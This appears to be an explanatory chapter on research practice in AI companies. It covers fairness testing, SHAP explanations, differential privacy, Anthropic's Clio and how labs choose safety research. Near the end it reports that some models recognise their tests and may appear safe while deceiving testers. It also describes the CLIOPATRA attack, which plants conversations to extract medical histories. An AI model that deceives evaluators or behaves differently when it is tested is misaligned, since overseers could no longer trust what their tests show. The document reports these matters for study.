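Equalising the true-positive rates leaves a large gap in selection rates. Equalising selection rates instead reverses the gap in true-positive rates, so that a good borrower in group A now has a worse chance of approval than one in group B. Even a perfect model, which approved everyone who would repay and nobody else, wouldn't remove the conflict. Its true-positive rate would be 100 per cent in both groups, but its selection ratio would be only 0.625, because 800 people in one group would repay and 500 in the other.

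The bank could in theory satisfy both measures at once, but it is hard to see who would gain. It would have to give group B's 800 loans to 450 people who would repay and 350 who would not. It would then be lending to 70 per cent of group B's bad risks, compared with 40 per cent of group A's, while still turning away 50 good borrowers.

There are serious arguments for each rule. With a single cut-off, two people who pose the same risk get the same answer. Equal true-positive rates give people who would repay the same chance of a loan in either group. The case for equal selection rates is strongest if group B repays less because earlier lenders treated it badly, since the other two rules would then perpetuate that injustice. But a bad loan also hurts the borrower, and under equal selection 320 members of group B end up with debts they can't pay, eight times as many as under the single cut-off.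 A researcher can calculate these results, but choosing a rule also requires a moral judgement about what the bank owes its applicants.

Real data are also less complete than these. A bank can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can calculate its selection rates but has to estimate its true-positive rates.

### Running a fairness test

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) believed that their paper, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, was the first systematic study of how commercial product teams deal with fairness problems. They interviewed 35 people on 25 teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' difficulties were. They approached some teams because the press had covered unfair behaviour in their products, so the interviewees probably cared about fairness more than most practitioners.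 Many others they contacted declined, often because they feared that their company's name would leak. The study is old for this field, but a fairness test still goes through much the same stages.

The tester starts by deciding what would count as harm. A loan model can deny somebody money, which researchers call an allocative harm. Other systems cause representational harms, such as spreading a demeaning stereotype. One team in the study found that its image captioner often labelled female doctors as nurses. Academic researchers had mostly designed metrics for allocative harms, and teams working on search, captions or chatbots often could not find one that suited their product. Several teams met and tried to imagine everything that might go wrong.

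The tester then chooses which groups to compare. A technical director told Holstein and colleagues that the right groups depend on the task. Most people think of sex and ethnicity, but for software that marks essays, it may matter more whether the writer is a native speaker. A team can easily miss a group it knows little about. A developer of an image captioner recalled complaints that it recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major stars from others. The obvious remedy was to add more pictures, but the developer did not know what a Taiwanese celebrity was supposed to look like.

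The test data must include enough people from each group. If the bank's test set contains only 25 good borrowers from group B and the model approves 18 of them, the measured approval rate is 72 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 52 to 86 per cent. With a range that wide, researchers can't tell whether the gap between the groups is large or small.

The company often does not know who belongs to which demographic group, sometimes because the law or a customer's policy stops it from asking. A team working on automated hiring built a tool, the "SETHtimator", that guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it. It was buggy, and interviewees more generally worried that such tools could also be biased and would need their own audits. An education company can sometimes get demographic figures for a whole school, but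 these are misleading if only the gifted pupils use the product.

The answers treated as correct in the data can also be biased. An engineer on an essay-scoring team wanted to test its human markers for bias by mixing in essays rewritten in another group's style, with the same content, and checking whether the marks changed.

The researchers next choose a fairness metric, which means choosing between the rows of the loan table. In 2018, only 23 per cent of the survey respondents whom Holstein and colleagues asked thought it "very" or "extremely" accurate to say that their team had fairness metrics.

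If the test reveals a problem, the team can collect more data, retrain the model with a different objective, adjust its outputs or change the product. The separate cut-offs in the loan example adjust the outputs, and the law may forbid them in some settings. Academic work at the time mostly treated the data as fixed and altered the model, but most interviewees thought the training data was the best place to intervene. Of the survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73 per cent had collected more training data. They seldom knew how much they needed. One manager described the method as "hope and trial and error", and a developer on the same team said that each attempt could take two weeks.

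Changing the product is sometimes much easier than improving the model. One captioning team replaced both "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional", which stopped the insulting captions but did not make the model any better at recognising a doctor. An image search team tried to address searches for "CEO" returning mostly white men. In its user studies, many people were uncomfortable with the company "manipulating" results, because they saw image search as an objective view of society.

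Finally, the team runs the test again and checks what else the fix has changed. Interviewees described cases in which the metrics improved but users found the product worse for their purposes. Blocking certain outputs sometimes harmed a different group of users. Some faults appear only after release, and 51 per cent of respondents said it was at least "very" accurate that their teams often found serious problems at that stage. The team then has to do a small investigation of each complaint to find out whether the error is isolated or part of a pattern.

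### How SHAP divides up a prediction

When the bank refuses someone, an explainability researcher can estimate how much each input contributed to her score, which is called feature attribution. For models that work on tables of data, researchers usually compute Shapley values, which *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes as the de facto standard. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to share winnings among players who cooperated. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned the idea into a method called SHAP, in which the players are the model's inputs and the winnings are the difference between this person's prediction and the average one.

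Suppose the model gives the average applicant a 65 per cent chance of repaying and Maria a 35 per cent chance. It uses two inputs, her income and her number of missed payments. SHAP divides the 30-point difference into one share for each input.

To do this, it estimates what the model would predict if it knew only some of the inputs. Say that knowing only Maria's income lowers the prediction to 55 per cent, and knowing only her missed payments lowers it to 50. The size of each contribution then depends on which input the model learns first:

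- Income first: income takes away 10 points, and missed payments take away the other 20.
- Missed payments first: they take away 15 points, and income takes away the other 15.

SHAP averages over the possible orders. Income gets −12.5 points and missed payments get −17.5, which add up to −30.

With more inputs there are more orders to average. If a model has n inputs and v(S) is its expected prediction when it knows only the inputs in a set S, the contribution of input i is

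φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change that i makes when it joins S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing input must have a contribution of zero, and if a model changes so that an input matters more, its contribution must not fall. The number of sets doubles with each extra input and passes a million at 20, so SHAP usually relies on approximations. The calculation is quick for a linear model with independent inputs, where each contribution is the input's weight multiplied by its difference from the average. If each missed payment lowers the score by five points, and Maria has missed four when the average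 applicant has missed one, the contribution is −15.

### What an attribution leaves out

The sums are exact, but calculating v(S) requires a choice. A model normally needs a value for every input, so the software has to fill in values for the inputs being treated as unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. The interventional version ignores what the known inputs suggest about the missing ones, while the conditional version takes it into account. The two can give very different results when inputs are correlated, as they usually are.

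Suppose a model uses only income, in a city where poor people all live in certain postcodes, and a low income lowers an applicant's prediction from 65 to 45 per cent. The interventional version gives income −20 and postcode 0, because the model doesn't use the postcode. The conditional version gives each of them −10, because you could expect 45 from either fact alone. A researcher needs the interventional version to find out what the model uses, and the conditional version to find out which facts about people go along with low predictions. A chart that isn't labelled with the version it shows can easily mislead a researcher with either aim.

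A SHAP explanation also depends on the comparison group. SHAP replaces the features it leaves out with values from a set of background records, so Maria may look poor compared with the bank's approved customers but ordinary compared with all its applicants. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes how a different background, different random samples or a retrained model can each change the explanation.

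An attribution is also a poor guide to how much changing an input would change the prediction. Maria's missed payments are credited with lowering her prediction by 17.5 points, but replacing her record with a typical one would raise it by 20, from 35 to 55, because the 17.5 is an average over two orders. The attribution also doesn't show what causes people to default. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses a small diabetes example to argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead about an input's relevance unless the analyst knows how the inputs affect one another.

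A counterfactual explanation, which names a small change that would reverse the decision, is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to do next. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank telling an applicant that it would have granted her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Finding a change that she could actually make is difficult, because a search for the smallest change may return an impossible one, such as being five years younger.

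### Who uses the explanations, and how well

To find out who was using explainability methods at work, Bhatt and colleagues drew on about 20 interviews with data scientists who had no explainability tools and about 30 with people whose organisations had experience of them. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice, so they were probably more interested in the subject than the average firm.

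Feature attribution was by far the most common method, and Shapley values were its most common form. The main users were the engineers who had built the models and wanted to check whether they relied on sensible inputs. People affected by the models' decisions seldom saw an explanation.

One firm in the study helped financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. Before launch, risk analysts reviewed the Shapley values to see whether the model used the inputs a person would use. The explanations were statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age", which could have helped a refused applicant understand or challenge the decision. Loan officers and other decision-makers could see these explanations, but applicants could not yet.

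The engineers did find real faults this way. A company that analysed video of drivers had one model to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks. Heatmaps of the image showed that the cheek model relied on the mouth, because people who smile also raise their cheeks. The company could inspect the heatmaps for a single video but had no useful way to combine those from 100 million frames.

Companies kept explanations internal for several reasons. The explanations often conflicted with experts' judgement, sometimes because the model had learned an accidental pattern. Some took too long to compute, and some might reveal private data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but its method kept returning the same few outliers, who influenced everyone's premium.

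If engineers are the main audience for explanations, it matters whether they read them correctly, which Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They interviewed six data scientists about problems in their ordinary work, planted those problems in American census data, and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the data, five with SHAP and six with a generalised additive model, which is simple enough that each input's effect can be drawn as a curve.

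One of the planted faults imitated a common way of filling in missing values. For a tenth of the high earners, the researchers had replaced their ages with the average, 38, so the charts showed a sudden jump in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. One could not explain the jump but decided that the chart "clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and free to download.

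Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts that the researchers had altered to show the least important inputs as the most important. These participants rightly had less confidence in the model, but few voiced suspicion, and they rated the model as no less ready for deployment than the others did. About two thirds of all participants thought it was ready. People who used the simpler model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP. The two tools explained different underlying models, so the survey compared two software packages and did not cleanly test the ideas behind them.

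These results make it harder to rely on explanations as a safeguard. An engineer who checks an attribution against common sense may catch a model that relies on the wrong part of a face. But people are good at inventing reasons for whatever a chart shows, and the participants in this study had far more training than a loan officer or an applicant would have.

### From improvised to established practice

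All three studies describe the field as it was by 2020. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is more recent. It reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, that collected evidence from people who work on AI in industry. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computing and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Two of them annotated the papers, and the whole team helped to group the findings into themes. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, and three were on Holstein's team in 2018.

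Their main finding is that the work has become more routine. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had were often reacting to a public scandal or acting on their own initiative. Some found biases by accident, and others had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for problems.

Studies published since about 2023 more often describe dedicated staff, regular procedures and tests that begin while a team is still deciding what to build. Before 2022, few practitioners knew the free fairness toolkits that Microsoft, IBM and Google had released. Many now use them, and some adapt SHAP to show the people they work with the inputs those people care about. Researchers in Germany found companies with formal explainability requirements from regulators, clients and internal policy. Some firms now count good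 documentation of a model's tests towards an employee's performance targets.

This change may partly reflect whom the researchers chose to interview. As companies created responsible-AI jobs, the researchers could more easily recruit people who held them, and such people will naturally describe an established practice. A study by Vaast is less open to this objection because it is based on interviews with the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They too thought that companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But they reported a change in attitudes, which is weaker evidence than a change in products.

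Nearly all of the 161 papers reported too little support from the company, and more than 120 found that practitioners, including those whose job is responsible AI, often lacked the knowledge to do it well. Several studies from 2021 to 2025 found that people who wanted to use fairness toolkits did not understand the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity. In the loan example, a bank that confused the two could equalise selection rates when it meant to give good borrowers the same chance. It would approve 220 more people in group B than that goal required, and 190 of them would default.

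Participants made other, equally basic mistakes. Some tried to remove bias by deleting applicants' sex from the data, but a model can often infer it from other inputs, and without it the team can no longer measure the gap between men and women. Others ran every metric in a toolkit and picked some to argue that their model was fair. A team can nearly always do this because the metrics conflict. Several studies since 2023 have also found the over-trust that Kaur and colleagues observed.

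Better training would help with these errors, but Deng and colleagues also blame the tools. Most toolkits test a finished model's predictions and offer little help with earlier decisions, such as what to predict and how to label the data. They also do little to account for differences between industries, such as healthcare and banking. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something designed for a particular application, industry or stage of development. One of the 19 proposed Farsight, which came out of work with ten practitioners and helps people spot possible harms while they are still sketching an application built on a language model.

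The review's evidence that practice has matured comes mainly from what American and European employees say about their own work. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, watching people at work as Kaur and colleagues did, and only two ran controlled experiments. Most participants were Western. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of studies that included Americans, about 80 per cent in one place and 38 per cent in another, but they count only nine studies with participants from Asia.

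### What generative models change

The loan model gives one answer about each person, and the bank eventually learns whether that answer was right for the people who get a loan. Generative models produce text or images of almost any kind, often with no later event to check them against. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to define a "fair output" when there are so many possible outputs and it is unclear which groups they affect.

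Suppose a company sells an assistant that drafts job references. A tester can request pairs of references that differ only in the person's name, and repeat this a thousand times. Some differences are easy to count, such as how often the assistant refuses or how long the letters are. Differences in wording may be more damaging, for example if the assistant calls men "brilliant" and women "reliable". To measure these, the tester has to decide which words count and choose a person or another model to judge them, and that judge may share the bias. Even if the test finds no bias in references, the assistant may still be biased in other uses, such as giving medical advice.

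Choosing a standard also becomes harder. When users ask for pictures of a chief executive, a company could aim to show women in proportion to their actual share of the job, in half the pictures, or as often as its users expect. Each standard is arguably fair. The users who objected to the altered image search in 2018 apparently preferred, or believed they preferred, the actual share.

Conversations pose another problem because a reply that would be harmless on its own can be harmful after twenty others. Interviewees in Holstein's study already wanted a way to simulate whole conversations and pick out the risky ones. Practitioners in recent studies still say that standard fairness software, written for classification models, can't assess a dialogue.

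Explaining generative systems is similarly difficult. SHAP divides a numerical output among a model's inputs, so it can't be applied directly to a paragraph of text. A researcher can attribute the probability of a single word to the words before it, but this does little to explain why the assistant gave a particular piece of advice. Designers and policy staff told researchers that they found generative systems more opaque than the older models.

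The work is also spread over more companies. The developer of a general-purpose model may have no data on the people who use it, while the firm that built the reference-writing assistant has that data but cannot see how the developer trained the model, so neither can run a complete fairness test alone. Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed concern older kinds of model, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to general-purpose models. The reviewers single out the frontier laboratories as places where researchers should now do such studies.

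## What do privacy researchers do in a company?

If a company wants to train a writing assistant on its employees' emails, a privacy lawyer decides whether it may use the emails, for what purpose, and how long it may keep them. A privacy researcher measures what the trained assistant could reveal about the people in those emails and tries to limit it. The company needs the researcher because the assistant could output employees' home addresses even if they had validly consented to the training. It also needs the lawyer, since preventing such leaks doesn't give the company the right to use the emails.

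Deleting names from the emails is not enough, because a job title, a town and an illness can together identify one person. Researchers therefore want a limit that holds whatever else an outsider already knows.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the usual way to set such a limit. It requires a system to behave almost the same whether or not any one record is in its data. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use it, according to NIST, the American standards body.

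Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and a procedure M that involves some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, so a smaller ε means stricter privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which is zero in the simplest cases.

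Randomised response, an old survey technique, is one of those cases. Suppose the company wants to know how many of its 1,000 employees have pasted confidential documents into a chatbot. Each employee secretly uses a random device to decide whether to answer truthfully, with probability 3/4, or give the opposite answer, with probability 1/4. An employee who has pasted documents therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio between these probabilities is 3, and it is the same in reverse for "no", so e^ε = 3 and the privacy loss, ε, is ln 3, or about 1.1.

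If a manager thought there was a 30 per cent chance that one employee, Tom, had done it, Tom's "yes" raises that to only 56 per cent. The company can still estimate the overall share. If the true share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is ¾p + ¼(1 − p), which is ¼ + p/2. When 400 of the 1,000 say "yes", the best estimate of p is 30 per cent. The random device gives this estimate a margin of error of about five percentage points, whereas honest answers from all 1,000 would give the exact share.

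Privacy losses add up. If the company repeats the survey with fresh randomness and Tom says "yes" again, the total loss is 2 ln 3 and the manager's estimate rises to 79 per cent. Researchers therefore treat ε as a budget that each new use of the data draws on.

A claim that a product is "differentially private" means little without the numbers behind it. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) partly because a software vendor might promise that nobody could ever be re-identified. Differential privacy guarantees less than that, as Tom's case shows.

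### Training a model privately

In ordinary training, a model works through examples in batches. For each example, the software calculates a gradient, the change to the model's parameters that would make it predict that example better, and then applies the average. An unusual email can have a large effect on that average. Private training changes the procedure:

1. Draw the batch at random.
2. Calculate each example's gradient separately.
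3. "Clip" the gradients by shrinking any that exceed a fixed length. If the limit is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise, scaled to the limit.
5. Divide by the batch size, update the model, and add this step's privacy loss to the running total.

Clipping caps what one example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size, much as the random device hid Tom's answer.

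Google used this method to train a language model with a billion parameters from scratch. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state its privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ in *VaultGemma*, the model's technical report. One training sequence can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 7.4, plus δ. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences in a typical batch. Large batches help because the same noise is spread over more examples. In an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise training a much smaller model on much larger batches than one would without privacy.

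The table gives scores, in per cent, for VaultGemma and the two models Google compared it with.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019, not private) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

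Google concludes that private training now yields models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier, though VaultGemma scores clearly lower than GPT-2 on HellaSwag. VaultGemma's heavy loss on trivia is unsurprising, because many such facts appear in few documents and the method limits what a model can learn from a few. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe, while Gemma 3 used a newer recipe.

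Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that when a private model fails to learn a rare fact, it tends to invent something rather than leave the fact out. They fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some of them about AI products that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained. They then had it write the articles from their titles and used another model to check each claim against the original article. On the AI topics, 37.7 per cent of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8 per cent after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9 per cent before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had learned nothing measurable about the new topics.

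The first drop, at ε = 16, was not statistically significant, although human checkers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. On science topics the loss was only about 2.5 points. But these privacy budgets are loose, since an ε of 8 allows a factor of about 3,000 and an ε of 16 allows nearly nine million. Real attacks usually achieve far less than the formula permits, but a company could lose accuracy this way and get almost no formal guarantee in return.

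### What counts as one record

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model answers essentially as if it had not been trained on that sequence, but if many sequences contain the fact, the model can usually supply it. Someone whose address appears on several web pages therefore gets weaker protection. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. The limit on ε is 2 for a single sequence and about 14 for seven copies taken together.

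For the email assistant, the company could treat everything one employee wrote as a single record. Sinha and McKenna recommend this user-level protection when a company knows which person each piece of data came from. It generally needs more noise or more users, and it still wouldn't protect an address that Tom's colleagues had all copied into their own emails.

Most companies start from a model someone else trained, and they can apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune it. This protects the fine-tuning data, such as emails, but not the personal data the model learned earlier. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

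### Testing what a model has memorised

Researchers also test models directly, since a programming error can break a privacy guarantee that holds in theory. To test VaultGemma for memorisation, Google took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens in the original. An identical continuation counted as exact memorisation, and one that differed by up to 10 per cent counted as approximate memorisation. All the earlier Gemma models reproduced some of their training text, though the newer ones reproduced less. The test detected no memorisation in VaultGemma.

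This test is demanding because it uses the 50 tokens that come before a secret, which a real attacker may not have. But it detects only near-copies, so an assistant that answers "Where does Tom live?" in its own words would pass even if it gave away his address.

Another kind of test, membership inference, tests whether a particular record was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. Revealing that a record was included can be a serious leak even if the model never reproduces any of the data. If a hospital trained a model only on HIV patients, knowing that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

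### Studying conversations without reading them

AI companies want to know what people use their assistants for, but the conversations contain medical, legal and business secrets. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses a model to read them. For each conversation, Claude answers a question such as "what is the topic?" and leaves out private details. The software groups similar answers and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another check removes any summary that contains private information. Analysts see the groups and their sizes. Anthropic estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

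Clio sorted 94 per cent of 19,476 invented conversations into the right broad categories. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final groups. Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy because it is hard to apply to free-text summaries, so Clio's protection depends on several imperfect filters applied one after another.

The privacy protections also make mistakes harder to find. In August 2026 Anthropic, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, described a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. None of the teams could read a conversation to check whether Claude had judged it correctly. If a question asks for each user's attitude to running, for example, Claude may decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions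 because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading groups.

Lawyers and researchers worked together on the pilot. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final study designs, and Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) shows how the company turned draft European guidance on anonymisation into three requirements that could be tested: an outsider should not be able to single out one person in the data, match them to information held elsewhere, or infer anything specific about them. A team at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to do these things. It could not identify any user, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project.

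Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz had more success with a different attack in *CLIOPATRA* (2026). They planted conversations among invented medical chats in a local copy of Clio. Knowing only a patient's age, sex and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the targeted chats, with almost no false results. The attack worked on fewer chats when the collection was larger.

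Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. An outsider would have to plant the conversations before knowing a study's question or dates, and the random sample, drawn from a very large volume of traffic, would have to include them. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may now have that information. The Imperial team worked from finished results, so its failure to identify anyone is little evidence about whether planted conversations would work. Anthropic's argument seems strong when the target is one particular user, because that user's own conversation would also have to be in the sample. The argument will become weaker if the company lets many more outsiders design studies.

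### How product staff see privacy work

People who do not specialise in privacy make many of the decisions about personal data. Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, interviewed 35 people at 25 companies who had done some privacy work on consumer AI products. They mostly described privacy as protection against familiar intrusions. Fourteen talked about leaks and unauthorised access, and ten about data that could be linked to a person. Only two mentioned reusing data for a purpose users had not agreed to, and nobody discussed attacks that reconstruct training data from a model. Some may have known about such attacks, because the interviewers deliberately did not prompt them. But since all of them had privacy experience, their colleagues probably know less.

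Legal compliance was the most common motive, mentioned by 19 people, while nine cited business advantages and five a sense of social responsibility. Compliance gets privacy work done, but it can also limit how much gets done. A lead designer who asked for more than the rules required met resistance because the product was already "compliant". Others had career reasons to avoid the subject, and one technical lead said that people who did the work properly got promoted more slowly. Five left privacy to another team, including an engineer who said there was a legal team for that. But a lawyer can approve the use of a dataset without knowing that the model will memorise parts of it, so perhaps nobody checks for memorisation in a company where engineers leave privacy to the lawyers.

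These people lacked guidance on their own product. Eighteen had received company privacy training, but they often found it too general to use. Some wanted a checklist for AI products or examples of how other teams had trained models without collecting users' data. Some could not follow where data went once several models and teams shared it. But better information may not be enough. The 25 developers interviewed for *We are not Future-ready* (2025), a European study, knew of ways to reduce privacy risks in AI but reported using them very little.

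### Where product plans and privacy collide

Product teams usually have a good reason to want more data. Seven of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed said privacy rules could make a model perform worse by leaving it with less data or less detail. A researcher who worked on advertising recommendations said the product couldn't give advertisers insights without tracking what people did. A job-matching company had a policy of deleting inactive customers' data, so it lost the history that its data scientists wanted as a baseline.

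Differential privacy can ease some of these conflicts. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies it to software that suggests code to programmers. With this method, a company could fine-tune such a tool on its own code so that the tool learns conventions that recur in thousands of files but not a password that occurs in one. The same approach could let a developer train a model on users' conversations with less risk that the model repeats them. Lawyers would still have to determine whether the users had agreed to the training.

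Personalisation for a single user and longer memory are harder. If a woman tells an assistant in March that she is pregnant, the product team wants it to remember this in June when she asks about flights. A method that hides any one person's data would defeat that purpose, so the researcher has to test whether her details can reach another account or turn up in a work email the assistant drafts for her. The researcher also has to test deletion, because removing the March conversation may leave the pregnancy in a summary the assistant wrote later. A court can also order a company to keep data it had promised to delete.

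Users could make some of this choice themselves. Practitioners who took part in *Privy* (2025), a study of a tool for spotting privacy risks in planned AI products, suggested letting people switch off particular capabilities instead of making them share all their data to get the full service. A user could then keep the assistant's memory on for travel and turn it off for health. The researcher would still have to check that the switch works, since an assistant that remembers a cancelled ski trip and a search for prams may still infer a pregnancy.

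## Who decides what is researched?

No company has enough researchers to look for every fault its models might have, so each has to choose what to study. Usually, leaders decide which dangers matter most, managers divide up staff and computing power, and researchers propose projects that fit those priorities and resources.

Companies seldom publish how they decide what to research, so outsiders have to work from strategy documents, published papers, and what researchers say when they drop a project or leave the company.

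### The danger that leaders fear most

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains in unusual detail how the company's fears about AI led to its list of research projects. Its leaders thought that AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within a decade. They relied on "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. They also believed that nobody knew how to make a very powerful system reliably behave well. A chess novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves, they wrote, and people would have the same difficulty supervising a system more capable than themselves.

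Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make AI safe, so it planned for three cases. If the problem is easy, existing training methods are nearly sufficient, and research that improves them may do the most good. If it is hard but solvable, the company also needs research into where those methods fail. If nobody can control a system more capable than people, safety researchers can help most by producing evidence strong enough to persuade the world to stop building one. Anthropic focused mainly on the second case, where it expected research to make the most difference.

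The company's projects followed from this and included interpretability, ways to supervise work that people can't check in full, and experiments that deliberately train dangerous traits into small, harmless models. The argument for interpretability, for example, depends on the belief that a model could deceive its testers. If the work on supervision succeeds and a model passes even very hard tests, it may be safe, or it may be clever enough to appear safe. More tests of the same kind can't settle which, but examining the inside of the model might. This argument looks stronger than it did in 2023, now that Opus 5.5 and Astra recognise many of their tests.

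At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, limited themselves to harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. The team, which includes DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, considered four sources of it:

- misuse, where a person uses the system to do damage;
- misalignment, where the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend;
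- mistakes, where the system does not know that its action will do harm;
- structural risks, which come from the way people, organisations and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault.

They chose to work on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, to prevent most disastrous mistakes, and they think structural risks often need new norms and institutions, which a developer can't easily supply.

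Shah and colleagues find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they prefer safeguards that a company can quickly add to its current training methods. Some theoretical approaches might give stronger guarantees but may not be ready by then. A team that expected to have until 2060 could reasonably choose those approaches instead.

This scope leaves out many harms. For example, if a chatbot has its facts wrong and gives a parent the wrong dose for a child's medicine, the agenda excludes the case both because the error is a mistake in this sense and because the poisoning of one child is not a disaster for humanity. Shah and colleagues accept that such risks matter but leave the work on them to others.

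Both documents explain the companies' reasoning, but neither gives the number of people or chips assigned to each project. A company that publishes its strategy is also trying to impress recruits, regulators and rivals.

### The tests that the next release needs

A safety framework turns a general fear of harm into specific research tasks with a deadline. In the procedure that Shah and colleagues describe, researchers work out how somebody could do severe harm with a model and which model abilities that would require. They build tests of those abilities, choose the score at which misuse becomes possible, and forecast when a model will reach it. The company has until then to prepare its safeguards, so researchers have to meet that date even if they would rather study something else.

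An incident can change what researchers work on even faster. Within two months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's researchers had built new tests in response and run them on Astra, presumably in place of other work they had planned for the summer.

Companies have other reasons to invest in tests. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out that a good result lets a company claim its model is safe, and that governments increasingly ask for such results. A company that designs its own tests can fit them to its systems and use technical details that outsiders lack, but it can also make the tests look rigorous while keeping them easy to pass.

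Researchers preparing a model for release tend to study questions they can answer before the launch date. This catches known faults reasonably well but is poorly suited to finding out whether a method will still work on models two generations later.

### Harm to users

Sometimes users and their families change the research agenda. Some people, including teenagers, have killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Several families have sued, and the US Senate has held hearings. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's "Model Policy" research team, spent her last year there leading research into how a model should respond when a user shows signs of emotional dependence or mental illness.

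This research is difficult because the right answer often depends on information the model doesn't have. A user who says that the chatbot is the only one who understands him may be joking, lonely or in danger. Sending everyone who sounds sad to a helpline will annoy most of them and may drive away someone who needed to talk, but a model that is always warm and available may deepen a user's dependence on it. Researchers have to decide which signs matter, write down what a good reply would be, and test the model's replies in long conversations as well as to single messages.

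The work has since become part of ordinary model training, including Astra's.

Legal and political pressure gave OpenAI a strong reason to treat the subject as urgent, even though the subject has little to do with the catastrophes that the laboratories' strategy papers focus on. The Decoder does not say that the lawsuits caused the research, and OpenAI could have noticed the problem in its own data.

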